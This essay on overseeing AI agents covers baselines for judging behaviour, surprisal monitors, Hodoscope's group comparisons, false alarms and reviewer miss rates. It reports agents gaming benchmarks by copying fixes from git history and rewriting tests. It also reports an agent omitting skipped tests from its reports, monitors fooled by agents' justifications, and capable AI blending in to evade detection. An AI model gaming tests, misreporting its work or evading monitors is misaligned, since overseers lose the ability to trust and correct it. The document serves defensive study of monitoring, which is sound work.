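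Their experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", is more convincing. GPT-4 read 100 people's weekly hours, along with grades for those hours and a description of the hobby as healthy or unhealthy. As with the stagnars, the blending depended on the question. GPT-4's spontaneous answers shifted towards the better-graded hours, but when the researchers asked for the average, it gave roughly the true one.

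### The same indigestion, two causes

Even a purely statistical question needs a comparison group. Kahneman and Miller illustrate this with an example from Hart and Honoré. A man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife says the parsnips caused it, but his doctor says the ulcer did and treats the meal as merely the occasion.

They are answering different questions. The wife remembers many days when her husband had the same ulcer and felt fine, so she wants to know why he has indigestion today, and her answer is the parsnips. The doctor sees many patients and wants to know why this one has indigestion when others don't, which the ulcer explains. Both answers are true, and each suggests a different remedy.

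An overseer can compare a model with its own past behaviour, as the wife does with her husband, or with other models on the same task, as the doctor does with other patients. The overseer can also compare it with a competent person doing the same work, or with its *specification*, a document in which the developer sets out how the model should behave. These last two are standards the model ought to meet, whereas the first two only describe how models actually behave.

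### One skipped test, four baselines

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug and check the fix with the project's 40 automated tests. One test needs a database that the agent cannot reach. The agent skips that test, the other 39 pass, and the agent reports that the task is finished without mentioning the skipped test.

Developers already look for this kind of behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists "coding deception" among its tests for deceptive interactions with users, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". The figures and the rule in the table below are invented.

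| Baseline | What the overseer finds | Does it call for explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own past behaviour | It skipped tests in 400 earlier sessions and left this out of 340 reports | No |
| Other models on the same task | They left it out of 20 reports in 100 | Yes: why this model and not the others? |
| A competent person | A good programmer would have mentioned it | Yes: why hide something the user needs to know? |
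| The written specification | "List every test that did not run" | Yes: why did the agent break the rule? |

An omission gives no reason to ask for an explanation if it is compared with the agent's past behaviour, because the agent leaves out skipped tests 85 per cent of the time. By that standard, the surprising sessions are the 60 in which it admitted skipping tests. Comparison with past behaviour would be useful if the habit were new. In November 2026, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reported that in two tests the models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. An overseer who had only the new models' results could not have noticed an increase.

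However, a comparison with the past does not show whether the past was good enough. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. That comparison alone does not show whether Astra is robust enough to release.

The overseer also has to know what the past behaviour was. People will form a norm from very little evidence. Kahneman and Miller illustrate this with a study in which participants learned about a single prison guard and generalised from him to guards as a group, even when the researchers had described him as atypical. A reviewer who has read two of an agent's transcripts may similarly feel that they know its habits, but only a count across many sessions would show what those habits are.

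The agent's behaviour does call for an explanation when compared with that of other models, which leave out skipped tests only 20 per cent of the time. Like the doctor, the overseer should look for something that distinguishes this model from the others, perhaps in its training, rather than something peculiar to this session. The comparison works only if the other models had the same task and the same missing database. It would also fail if all the models had the same fault, since 85 omissions in 100 would then look ordinary on both statistical baselines.

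A reviewer can compare a model with a competent programmer, who would probably write "one test skipped, no database access". That note takes a few seconds to write and may save a colleague from releasing broken code. This comparison is useful when nobody has written a rule or collected any figures. But "competent" already implies approval, and what the reviewer imagines the programmer doing may depend on how somebody words the question.

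In another study, Bear and Knobe asked people to rate descriptions of, among other things, high-school teachers. One teacher basically knew her material but was uninspiring. Another knew his well, was fun to listen to and had inspired some students to apply to college. People rated the dull teacher as more average (5.30 against 3.77 on a seven-point scale) but a much worse "good example" of a teacher (3.30 against 6.75). The two scored nearly the same as a "prototypical example" (4.78 and 4.67). A reviewer who pictures a *good* programmer may therefore expect more candour than one who pictures a *typical* programmer, who perhaps forgets to mention skipped tests too.

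Comparing an agent with a human can also lead overseers to ask needless questions. No competent person opens 300 files in a minute, but an agent that does may just be reading the project.

Under the rule in the table, comparing the agent's behaviour with the specification gives the clearest result. The agent had to list the test and did not, and the result is the same no matter how often it or any other model makes this omission.

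### Two scores instead of one

These results are a reason to record how unusual a behaviour is separately from how wrong it is. Suppose a reviewer scores both from 0 to 10. The skipped test might get 1 for unusualness, because this agent does it all the time, and 7 for wrongness. A harmless command that the agent has never run might get 7 for unusualness and 1 for wrongness. Both cases average 4, which hides the difference. For the skipped test, the reviewer needs to find out why the agent does this habitually, perhaps because its training rewarded reports that sounded finished. For the harmless command, the reviewer might check what was different about that session or decide not to investigate.

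Separate scores also make disagreements easier to settle. Two reviewers who disagree about whether the omission is "normal" may not notice at first that one means common and the other means acceptable. When the scores are separate, they can settle a disagreement about how common the omission is by counting how often it occurs.

Counting is better than asking a reviewer for an impression, because calculating an average takes only a list of numbers and a procedure, with no further judgement about whether the numbers are good or bad. Cowles and Knobe argue that people do not ordinarily compare things with a value-free average, and that this practice spread through science in the nineteenth century. Physicians of that period used the "normal state" of a body to mean a healthy one, but by 1897 the sociologist Émile Durkheim could describe a "normal" rate of suicide without seeming to imply that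 suicide was good. Patients still use the older meaning when they ask a doctor "Is this normal?" and hope to hear that it is nothing to worry about.

Measuring how unusual a behaviour is requires choosing a statistic. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) points out that the mean, the median and the most common value of a language model's possible outputs can be far apart. The same can happen with skipped tests. If 90 of 100 sessions have no skipped tests and the other ten have 30 each, the mean is three, while the median and the most common number are both zero. A session with one skipped test is then below the mean but above most other sessions. Anyone reporting an unusualness score should therefore state what it measures and which sessions or models it covers.

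Experienced reviewers may have a good sense of what is worth asking about, and could lose some of it by splitting their judgement in two. They can also record a hunch, but if they record only the hunch, nobody can later tell whether they let a behaviour pass because it was harmless or because it happened every day.

### When the specification is vague

Wrongness has to be scored against a standard, and a specification is often too vague to provide one. The rule in the table was easy to apply because it mentioned tests. Suppose the specification required only that the agent be open about its work. One reviewer might count the omission as a violation, while another might reply that the agent said nothing false and that anyone could find the skipped test in the log.

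*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar dispute. The study had three language models judge whether responses from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's published specification. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model under test supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged the response compliant because it introduced no scientific falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed, because deliberately leaving out well-established theories went against the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy.

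Of 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48 per cent as non-compliant or ambiguous, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each marked about 36 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed between 68 and 77 per cent of the time. Agreement among all three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the specification rather than carelessness.

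Some of the problems came from the specification itself. When a risky question had a possible legitimate use, answering it could break the safety rules, and refusing could break the instruction to assume good intentions. The specification was also too coarse to distinguish between some responses. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves and others only refused, but all the responses counted as compliant.

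These figures probably overstate the problem for routine work, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately wrote scenarios in which two values conflict. Whether an agent ran a test is easier to settle than what counts as an objective point of view. But the result can still depend on the judge. *SpecEval* (2025) found that some models consistently judged compliance more strictly than others, and that two of its three judges slightly favoured their own outputs when applying their own company's specification.

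Writing more detailed rules helps less than one might hope. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), language models sorted requirements from the EU's AI Act and from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, by whether an automated checker could decide them. Adding a decision procedure, rules for borderline cases and worked examples reduced the share of contested judgements by 30.9 percentage points for the AI Act and 19.6 for FINRA.

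But the models' answers to the newly settled cases were right only 57.7 per cent of the time. Replacing the eight worked examples with eight others that were equally correct raised accuracy to 75.9 per cent, about what the models would have scored by calling every case decidable. Greater agreement between judges therefore does not prove that a rule has become clearer in the right way. An organisation that adds examples to its specification should check the resulting judgements against cases where it already knows the answer.

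For skipped tests, a narrow rule avoids most of this difficulty. Software can compare the agent's report with the test program's own record of what ran, so nobody has to decide what "open" means. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and an agent can leave out many other things that a user would want to know. Reviewers will have to judge those omissions by what a competent person would have mentioned, and it will help if they write down their view of that before they look up how often the agent omits the information.

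## Flagging behaviour that departs from a baseline

A reviewer can check how often one agent leaves skipped tests out of its reports, but a monitor that reads a million sessions a month needs a rule it can apply to all of them. One approach is to score each behaviour by how far it departs from a *baseline*, the record or standard that defines what is usual, and flag the highest-scoring ones.

### Surprisal

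The simplest score of this kind is *surprisal*, which rises as a behaviour becomes less likely under the baseline. If p(*x*) is the probability of a behaviour *x*, then

surprisal(*x*) = −ln p(*x*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. A behaviour that was certain to happen scores zero, and each halving of the probability adds about 0.69.

Suppose a monitor has a record of the steps coding agents took on ordinary jobs, sorted into five kinds. The share of steps given for each kind is invented.

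| Kind of step | Share of baseline steps | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Read or search files | 50% | 0.69 |
| Edit code | 30% | 1.20 |
| Run tests | 15% | 1.90 |
| Read the git history | 4% | 3.22 |
| Delete a test | 1% | 4.61 |

With a threshold of 2.5 nats, the monitor flags any kind of step with a probability below about 8 per cent, which here includes only reading the git history and deleting a test. With a threshold of 4 nats, it flags only deleting a test.

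How the monitor scores steps matters as much as the threshold. Surprisals add up along a sequence, so an ordinary session of fifty steps, each with a probability of one half, totals about 35 nats. A monitor can avoid flagging sessions just for being long by scoring kinds of behaviour instead of exact sequences, or by averaging over the steps. It can also account for context, since deleting a test is much less surprising after a user has asked the agent to clear out old tests.

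Surprisal measures only how far behaviour departs from a statistical norm. The agent in the earlier example failed to mention skipped tests in 340 of 400 reports. If its own past behaviour is the baseline, another omission has a surprisal of 0.16 nats, while an honest report has a surprisal of 1.90 nats.

### A threshold from a period of accepted behaviour

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitoring system that predicts what an AI will do next and measures the surprisal of what the AI actually does. The monitoring system also estimates how much risk comes from the AI's data, hardware and model, and can restrict any of the three.

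The worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, is an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. During a baseline period it usually answered cautiously, for instance by citing a source or recommending a review. CENTRY therefore assigns a probability of 0.96 to a cautious answer and 0.04 to a confident answer that cites no source and suggests no review. A clinician then asks about using two medicines together, and the assistant replies that the combination needs no special review or monitoring. The surprisal of that answer is −ln 0.04, or 3.219 nats, which exceeds the threshold of 2.50, so CENTRY flags the answer for further investigation.

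Banerjee and Raju suggest setting the threshold from the upper tail of the surprisal scores in a baseline period, when the system was operating at an accepted level of risk. If the overseer has examples of risky events from controlled tests, they can instead choose a threshold that balances false alarms, missed events and delay.

Using a baseline period assumes that the accepted behaviour deserved to be accepted. If the assistant had always been overconfident, CENTRY would have learned to assign overconfident answers a high probability. A bad answer with a probability of 0.96 would then have a surprisal of only 0.04 nats. The method also assumes that the work has not changed much since the baseline period. If clinicians start asking about a new drug, surprisal may rise even though nothing is wrong with the assistant. The baseline also shifts over time because CENTRY keeps updating its predictions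 from new interactions.

Some behaviour will exceed the threshold even if nothing changes. In the medicines example, CENTRY's expected rate of surprising answers is one in 25, so it would keep flagging about 4 per cent of answers from an assistant that behaved exactly as before. If the organisation with a million sessions a month flagged the most surprising 1 per cent, it would get 10,000 flags a month, slightly more than its ten reviewers can read, regardless of how many were real problems.

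Banerjee and Raju write that surprise is "not itself a risk label", because an unexpected answer may be harmless and a harmful one may be expected. CENTRY estimates risk at every step, whether or not the step is surprising, and uses the surprisal threshold only to direct extra investigation. In the example, it rates the risk from the assistant's data at 0.977 on a scale from 0 to 1, against a limit of 0.3. It then turns off a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can answer confidently, although nobody has yet established whether the original answer was wrong. Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested CENTRY on a real system, so there is no evidence of how often its flags would be right.

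### Listed faults and unlisted ones

Many monitors look for known faults. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) calls this *supervised* monitoring. The monitor may use hand-written rules, such as one that flags any edit to a test file, or a language-model judge prompted with the kinds of cheating to look for. *Unsupervised* monitoring picks out behaviour that differs from other behaviour, without a list of faults, and leaves a person to decide whether the difference matters.

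A flag for a listed fault is easier to review because it comes with a reason, but the list contains only faults that somebody has thought of. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix known software bugs, some agents had run `git log` to find the official fix in the project's history. Zhong and colleagues showed one of these commands to Claude Opus 4.6, now an older model, and asked it to look for suspicious behaviour. The model called the command "a routine investigation step". When they described the trick and asked again, it recognised the problem immediately.

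This was a single command, and the judge's first answer was understandable because Git commands appeared in every run that Superconductor audited, and most of those runs were not contaminated. Zhong and colleagues do not report whether a judge that knows about the trick would wrongly flag honest agents. Still, the judge evidently had the knowledge to recognise the fault but did not apply it until someone pointed the fault out.

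In a post about the work, Saxena describes another weakness of language-model monitors. When an agent cheated and gave a sophisticated justification, the monitor often accepted it. Saxena suggests this may be because developers train agents and monitors in similar ways.

Other researchers build detectors specifically for agents' behaviour. *TrajAD* (2026) describes one trained on good agent sessions and on versions that the researchers altered to contain mistakes. The trained detector told the two apart better than general-purpose language models, which struggled. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that older methods of finding outliers are fast but miss differences in meaning, while language-model judges are accurate but took more than half a second per check, compared with 32 milliseconds for the paper's detector. Both projects tested their detectors on artificial examples, so the results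 may not carry over to faults the researchers didn't anticipate.

### How Hodoscope compares groups

Hodoscope, which Zhong and colleagues released in April 2026, starts with at least two groups of sessions, such as those from several models taking the same test or from one model working under different conditions. It splits each session into single actions, and a language model summarises what the agent did and why it seems to have done it, in about ten words each. The summaries leave out file and project names, so similar actions in different projects get nearly identical summaries. For example, a command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a particular file becomes a note that the agent read part of a source file to inspect the surrounding logic.

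Another model turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. Similar summaries get similar lists. Hodoscope uses the lists to place every action on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.

It then estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map. The method, kernel density estimation, puts a small smooth hill on every action and adds up the hills. It scales every group to the same total, so a group with 900 actions can be compared fairly with one that has 9,000.

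The next step is the subtraction. For group *g* at a point *p* on the map, the *density difference* is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1 ÷ (K − 1)) × Σ f_h(p)

where f_g(p) is the density of group *g* at that point, *K* is the number of groups, and the sum runs over every group *h* other than *g*. In words, it is the group's own density minus the average density of the other groups. If three models have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 at some point, the difference for the first model is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. The map shows positive differences in red and negative ones in blue.

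A reviewer can click on the red patches to read the actions there, or follow Hodoscope's suggested order. That order starts with an action from the place where the group stands out most. Hodoscope then gives each remaining action a weight that grows with the density difference, multiplies that weight by the distance to the nearest action already chosen, and picks the action with the highest result. Including the distance keeps the reviewer from reading many similar actions in a row.

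Hodoscope does not judge whether an action is wrong. A red patch may only mean that one model prefers a different way of debugging.

### The flaw in Commit0

In the Commit0 test, an agent is given a real software project with most of the code removed and has to rewrite the missing code. The original code was still in the project's git history, and nobody had noticed that agents could look it up. When Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on the test, a group of git-history commands stood out for one of them, MiniMax-M2.5. The researchers read some of those actions and found that the agent had searched the history for the original code and copied it.

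After the flaw was reported, the maintainers removed the history and scored the models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent. Scores also fell for four other models: GPT-5.2-Codex from 62.5 to 50.0, DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner from 31.2 to 18.8, MiniMax-M2.1 from 25.0 to 12.5, and Kimi-K2-Thinking from 18.8 to 6.2.

The scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, each of the four other models solved two fewer tasks, and any one of those falls could be partly luck. MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer, falling from eight to three, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, which is much harder to attribute to chance. OpenHands, the group whose agent records Zhong and colleagues used, notes that the model had earned its strong scores while finishing unusually quickly, which alone could have led someone to ask why.

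Hodoscope also found cheating that researchers already knew about on two other tests. On ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, the map showed GPT-5 rewriting tests and adding special cases to the code to satisfy them. On SWE-bench, it showed that a model called iQuest-Coder-V1 had been reading the git history. Only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions involved `git log`, but they formed a visible patch. Zhong and colleagues say each of the three discoveries took them less than ten minutes and no more than 12 actions.

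They then measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching one that was itself cheating. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Order in which the reviewer reads | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope's order | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope's order without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Worst fit with the other groups' clusters first | 4 | 20 | 87 |
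| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the number of actions a reviewer had to read to find cheating by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random sampling. On Commit0 that meant only five fewer actions, because 17 per cent of MiniMax-M2.5's actions matched the researchers' definition of cheating and random sampling soon finds one. On ImpossibleBench, where 1.1 per cent of actions matched, it meant nearly ninety fewer.

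These counts probably make the method look better than it is. They cover only the group that contained the cheating, whereas a reviewer with 15 models to check would have to look at the other groups too. They also stop when the reviewer reaches a cheating action, whether or not the reviewer would recognise it. A person who reads a single `git log` command may dismiss it as routine, just as the judge did. The map makes that less likely by showing how much more often one model runs such commands than the others.

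Hodoscope is fairly cheap to run. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, mostly for the summaries. At that rate, processing a million sessions a month, with fifty actions each, would cost nearly $150,000. An organisation could process only a sample, or use cheaper models, which did about as well in the tests.

### Why repetition in one group matters more than rarity

Searching for the rarest actions overall would mostly turn up harmless oddities, such as a mistyped command or a strange file in one project. But a model is likely to reuse a trick that works, so the trick may be common in that model's sessions and rare in other models' sessions.

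Suppose ten models take 1,000 actions each. One model copies from the git history 170 times and the others never do. Copying makes up 1.7 per cent of all 10,000 actions, so its surprisal is 4.1 nats. A mistyped command that occurs only once scores 9.2, so a monitor that ranks by surprisal will list every one-off mistake ahead of the copying. Comparing each model's rates with those of the others reverses the order. Copying accounts for 17 per cent of one model's actions and none of the others', a difference of 0.17, while the difference for the mistyped command is 0.001.

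The third row of the table is for HDBSCAN, which finds clusters in the other groups' actions and ranks first the target model's actions that fit those clusters worst. The ranking doesn't depend on whether the target model repeats an action, so a single odd action can rank as high as a repeated one. HDBSCAN did worse than Hodoscope on all three tests and worse than random on SWE-bench, even though Zhong and colleagues tuned it using the right answers.

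The second row shows the results without comparing groups, when Hodoscope starts with the kinds of action that the target model performs most often. This was just as fast as with the comparison on Commit0, and nearly as fast on SWE-bench. Only ImpossibleBench shows a large benefit from the comparison, and the results without it varied widely there. The tests therefore support concentrating on what a model does repeatedly more than they support comparing it with other models.

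Comparing groups also gives the reviewer a specific question to ask, such as why this model reads the history so much more than other models do on the same tasks.

### What security experts said for and against

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how people outside AI companies might detect an AI system operating beyond human control. They interviewed 14 unnamed specialists in fields including computer security, open-source investigation and AI safety.

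One AI safety researcher favoured anomaly detection for catching new kinds of threat, and thought no other current method did this better. It needs only a definition of normal behaviour and flags whatever does not fit. It can also catch the misuse of legitimate tools. Bollinger and colleagues give the example of a data backup, which is normal during business hours but suspicious if it goes to an external server at three in the morning. A monitor that only checks against a list of malicious files would miss this, because the command and the software are both authorised.

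An AI security engineer who had worked in security detection was much less hopeful. The engineer described years of attempts to flag abnormal server or browser behaviour automatically and said, "we never really succeeded at that". *Signatures*, descriptions of known threats that people select and write by hand, had worked better.

Several interviewees also expected a capable AI to avoid looking unusual. The safety researcher who recommended anomaly detection conceded that a sufficiently advanced system could blend into normal behaviour. A security practitioner said human attackers had already done this. Defenders had learned to recognise automated attacks by their regular timing, so attackers randomised it, and defenders then tried to identify the randomising algorithms.

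The three experts who assessed possible signs of an autonomous AI considered a system's outputs more reliable evidence than the timing of its actions. They thought an agent might reveal its autonomy by doing far more than its task required, or by using very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. For example, an autonomous AI might disguise a whole program where a human attacker might disguise only one function. A monitor could look for these signs by comparing the behaviour with the task, without knowing how often agents behave that way. Another interviewee preferred to focus on whether the outputs were bad, which means applying a prescriptive norm instead of a statistical one.

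All of this evidence about misbehaving AI is indirect. The experts were extrapolating, because at the time of the study there was no confirmed, well-documented case of a fully autonomous AI carrying out a rogue attack. The engineer's practical experience was with servers and browsers, whose users behave in many different ways for their own reasons. Comparing 15 models on the same set of coding tasks should be easier. Signatures are also limited because, according to one interviewee, agents increasingly write custom infrastructure for each deployment, which leaves no common pattern to describe.

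The engineer's experience and the Commit0 result both suggest using comparisons to discover new faults and rules to catch them when they recur. Once a reviewer has found agents copying from the git history, a simple program can check each submission against the history and flag any match.

Passing a discovery on to a language-model judge is less reliable. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to the judge's prompt and measured how much cheating it caught when it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest runs. The share caught rose from 36 to 44 per cent with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but fell from 86 to 58 per cent with the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers suggest the examples may have led GPT-5.4-mini to focus on those patterns. An organisation that adds examples to a judge's prompt should therefore test the judge again before relying on it.

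### Faults that a comparison cannot show

A method that looks for patches on a map will probably miss something that happens only once or twice. For example, Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, among roughly 481 million transcripts, would not have formed a patch. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say finding such cases would probably require extra assumptions or a targeted search.

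Comparisons also fail when every group has the same fault. If all three models in the earlier example had a density of 0.30 at the map point for reading the git history, the difference for each would be 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, and the map would show no red there even though all three were copying.

On Commit0, five models lost points when the git history was removed, and *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* also names Claude Opus among the models that copied from it. Although several models shared the behaviour, it stood out because MiniMax-M2.5 read the history much more than the rest. If they had all read it equally, comparing the models would have given the reviewer no reason to look there.

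Comparing the same models on Commit0 and on a test with no history to read might still have exposed the copying. But that works only if the fault depends on the test. If every model leaves bad news out of its reports on every task, no comparison between groups will reveal the omission, and the reviewer can find it only by using a standard from outside the models' own behaviour.

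## Rare problems, false alarms and reviewers' shifting standards

A monitor can look for the right fault and still raise mostly false alarms because the fault is rare. In the running example, 100 of the organisation's million monthly sessions contain a serious problem. Suppose its monitor flags 90 per cent of those sessions and only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The reviewers then get 90 flags for real problems and 9,999 false alarms.

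### How many flags are real

The share of flags that turn out to be real problems is the monitor's *precision*. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives it from the base rate *b*, the *detection rate* *d* (the share of real problems that the monitor flags) and the *false-alarm rate* *f* (the share of harmless sessions that it flags):

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Only 0.9 per cent of the monitor's flags are correct (0.00009 ÷ (0.00009 + 0.009999)), even though it is right about 99 per cent of harmless sessions.

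Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, brought this argument to computer security. The 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, credits the idea behind the argument to earlier work by Matthews and illustrates it with a medical test. The test is 99 per cent accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, the same base rate as in the running example. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, which Axelsson admits was a surprise. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the *base-rate fallacy*.

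Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would still care about the alarm. Research on people who run power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device sooner, when half its alarms were false. Burglars can exploit this distrust. According to a 1948 source that Axelsson cites, the best time to get past an alarm is during working hours, when the staff are used to hearing it go off for nothing.

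Catching more of the real problems hardly improves precision. If the monitor in the running example caught all 100 instead of 90, its precision would rise only from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would raise precision to 47 per cent, because only about 100 false alarms would remain alongside the 90 correct flags.

That is a demanding target. *Hodoscope* measured how much cheating its language-model judges caught at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms a month here. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested judges that looked for hidden intentions in models' outputs. Claude Opus 4, now an old model, wrongly flagged 15 per cent of harmless outputs when it knew which category to look for and 66 per cent when it did not. OpenAI's o3 instead missed more hidden intentions without the category, with its miss rate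 rising from 22 to 52 per cent. Current models may do much better, but a monitor looking for trouble in general, without a list, is in the harder of these two situations.

A precision of 0.9 per cent is still useful. A reviewer has to read about 112 flagged sessions to find one serious problem, compared with about 10,000 sessions picked at random. At ten minutes each, that is 19 hours of reading instead of 1,667. The organisation's ten reviewers can read 9,600 sessions a month, which is nearly all the flags, but they could not open an inquiry into each one. A flag from this monitor is good enough to justify ten minutes of reading, and a flag from the 47 per cent monitor might justify a demand for explanation by itself.

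### Why a second check may not help

If one monitor isn't precise enough, a second can check its flags. Suppose the second monitor has the same error rates as the first. It keeps 81 of the 90 real flags and only 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so precision rises to 45 per cent. The second monitor reads only about 1 per cent of all sessions, so it can be a slower and more expensive model.

This works only if the two monitors make their mistakes independently. The second monitor's false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is an average over all harmless sessions, but the harmless sessions it now has to judge are the ones the first monitor wrongly flagged. Many of these will contain behaviour that looks bad. For example, if a security engineer asked an agent to try to guess passwords, the transcript would look much like an attack. The table shows what happens if the second monitor repeats more of the first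 one's false alarms but still keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags.

| Share of the first monitor's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 45% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.8% |

In the last row, the second monitor makes things slightly worse, because it drops nine real problems and no false alarms.

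Two language models may make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same text or because an organisation gave them nearly the same instructions. They also read the same log, which won't show permission that the engineer gave in a meeting. They can miss the same problems as well as raise the same false alarms. Saxena suggests that monitors accept an agent's clever justifications because developers train monitors and agents in similar ways. That would apply to the second monitor as much as to the first.

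Two people don't reliably miss fewer rare targets than one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that when two people searched the same images, one study found fewer misses and another found no improvement.

An organisation can measure how often two monitors raise the same false alarms. It can run the second monitor on a few hundred cases that the first flagged and reviewers investigated and cleared, then count how many the second also flags. It can also give the second monitor different information, such as the user's original request or the permissions that an administrator granted, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

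### Forgetting how common the sign is

A reviewer who remembers that serious problems are rare can still misjudge a flag by forgetting how often harmless sessions show the same sign. Suppose an agent deleted a log file last month before copying customer data to an outside server, and everyone on the team has read the transcript. When another agent deletes a log file this month, it looks sinister, but the team can't tell how much it means without knowing how often harmless sessions include the same step.

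The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the share of problem sessions that show a sign, divided by the share of harmless sessions that show it. Bayes' rule has a simple form that uses it:

odds of a problem after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

In the running example, the odds before seeing anything are 1 to 9,999. The shares in this table are invented.

| Sign | Problem sessions | Harmless sessions | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the session is a real problem |
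|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a log file | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.02% |
| Opens a file of passwords | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 1% |
| Sends a password to an outside server | 20% | 0.001% | 20,000 | 67% |

Agents delete a log file in most of the bad sessions, which is why the team remembers it, but this is nearly worthless as evidence because agents routinely delete log files to tidy up. Sending out a password is the best evidence in the table, but a monitor that looked only for that would miss 80 of the 100 serious problems.

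In Superconductor's audit, every run included git commands, whether or not it was contaminated. The commands therefore had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and seeing one should not have changed anyone's estimate of whether a run was contaminated.

Even a strong warning sign produces mostly false alarms when the problem is rare enough. Suppose the agent's code matched an earlier fix line for line in 60 per cent of contaminated runs and 0.5 per cent of the others, a likelihood ratio of 120. In that audit, where about one run in seven was contaminated, a match would mean a 95 per cent chance of contamination. In the running example, where serious problems are much rarer, a sign with the same ratio would mean only a 1.2 per cent chance of one.

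Norm theory helps explain why people neglect the harmless sessions. People readily generalise from a single example, as they did in the study of the atypical prison guard. One vivid incident leaves a team with a strong idea of what a bad session looks like, but not of how many harmless sessions look the same. Reviewers who read only flagged sessions are especially badly placed to estimate that number because they rarely see ordinary sessions. Before turning a detail of an incident into a new rule, a team can often get the number by searching last month's logs and counting how often the detail occurs.

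### Rare targets that people miss

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer who reads a flagged transcript will recognise any real problem in it. People are worse at this when real problems are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching a display are much more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*.

Experts also miss more problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so that about 1 per cent of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half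 the cases were cancers, and missed 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work.

The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew the single session was a study. But the researchers point out that people should, if anything, try harder when they believe a real patient is waiting.

In the running example, reviewers who read flags with a precision of 0.9 per cent face about the same rarity of real problems as the radiologists did in the clinic. With a precision of 47 per cent, the rarity is about the same as in the single session. If the same miss rates applied, the reviewers would recognise 63 of the 90 real problems with the less precise monitor and 79 with the more precise one. Reviewing transcripts differs from reading mammograms, so the exact numbers are not reliable, but fewer false alarms could well improve the reviewers' judgement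 as well as save them time.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They distinguished *sensitivity*, how well people can tell targets from everything else, from the *criterion*, how much evidence people want before reporting a target. Rarity had no significant effect on sensitivity, but it made the criterion much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations. That is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

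People also tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred flags in a row might therefore read less of the next transcript and also want stronger evidence from it.

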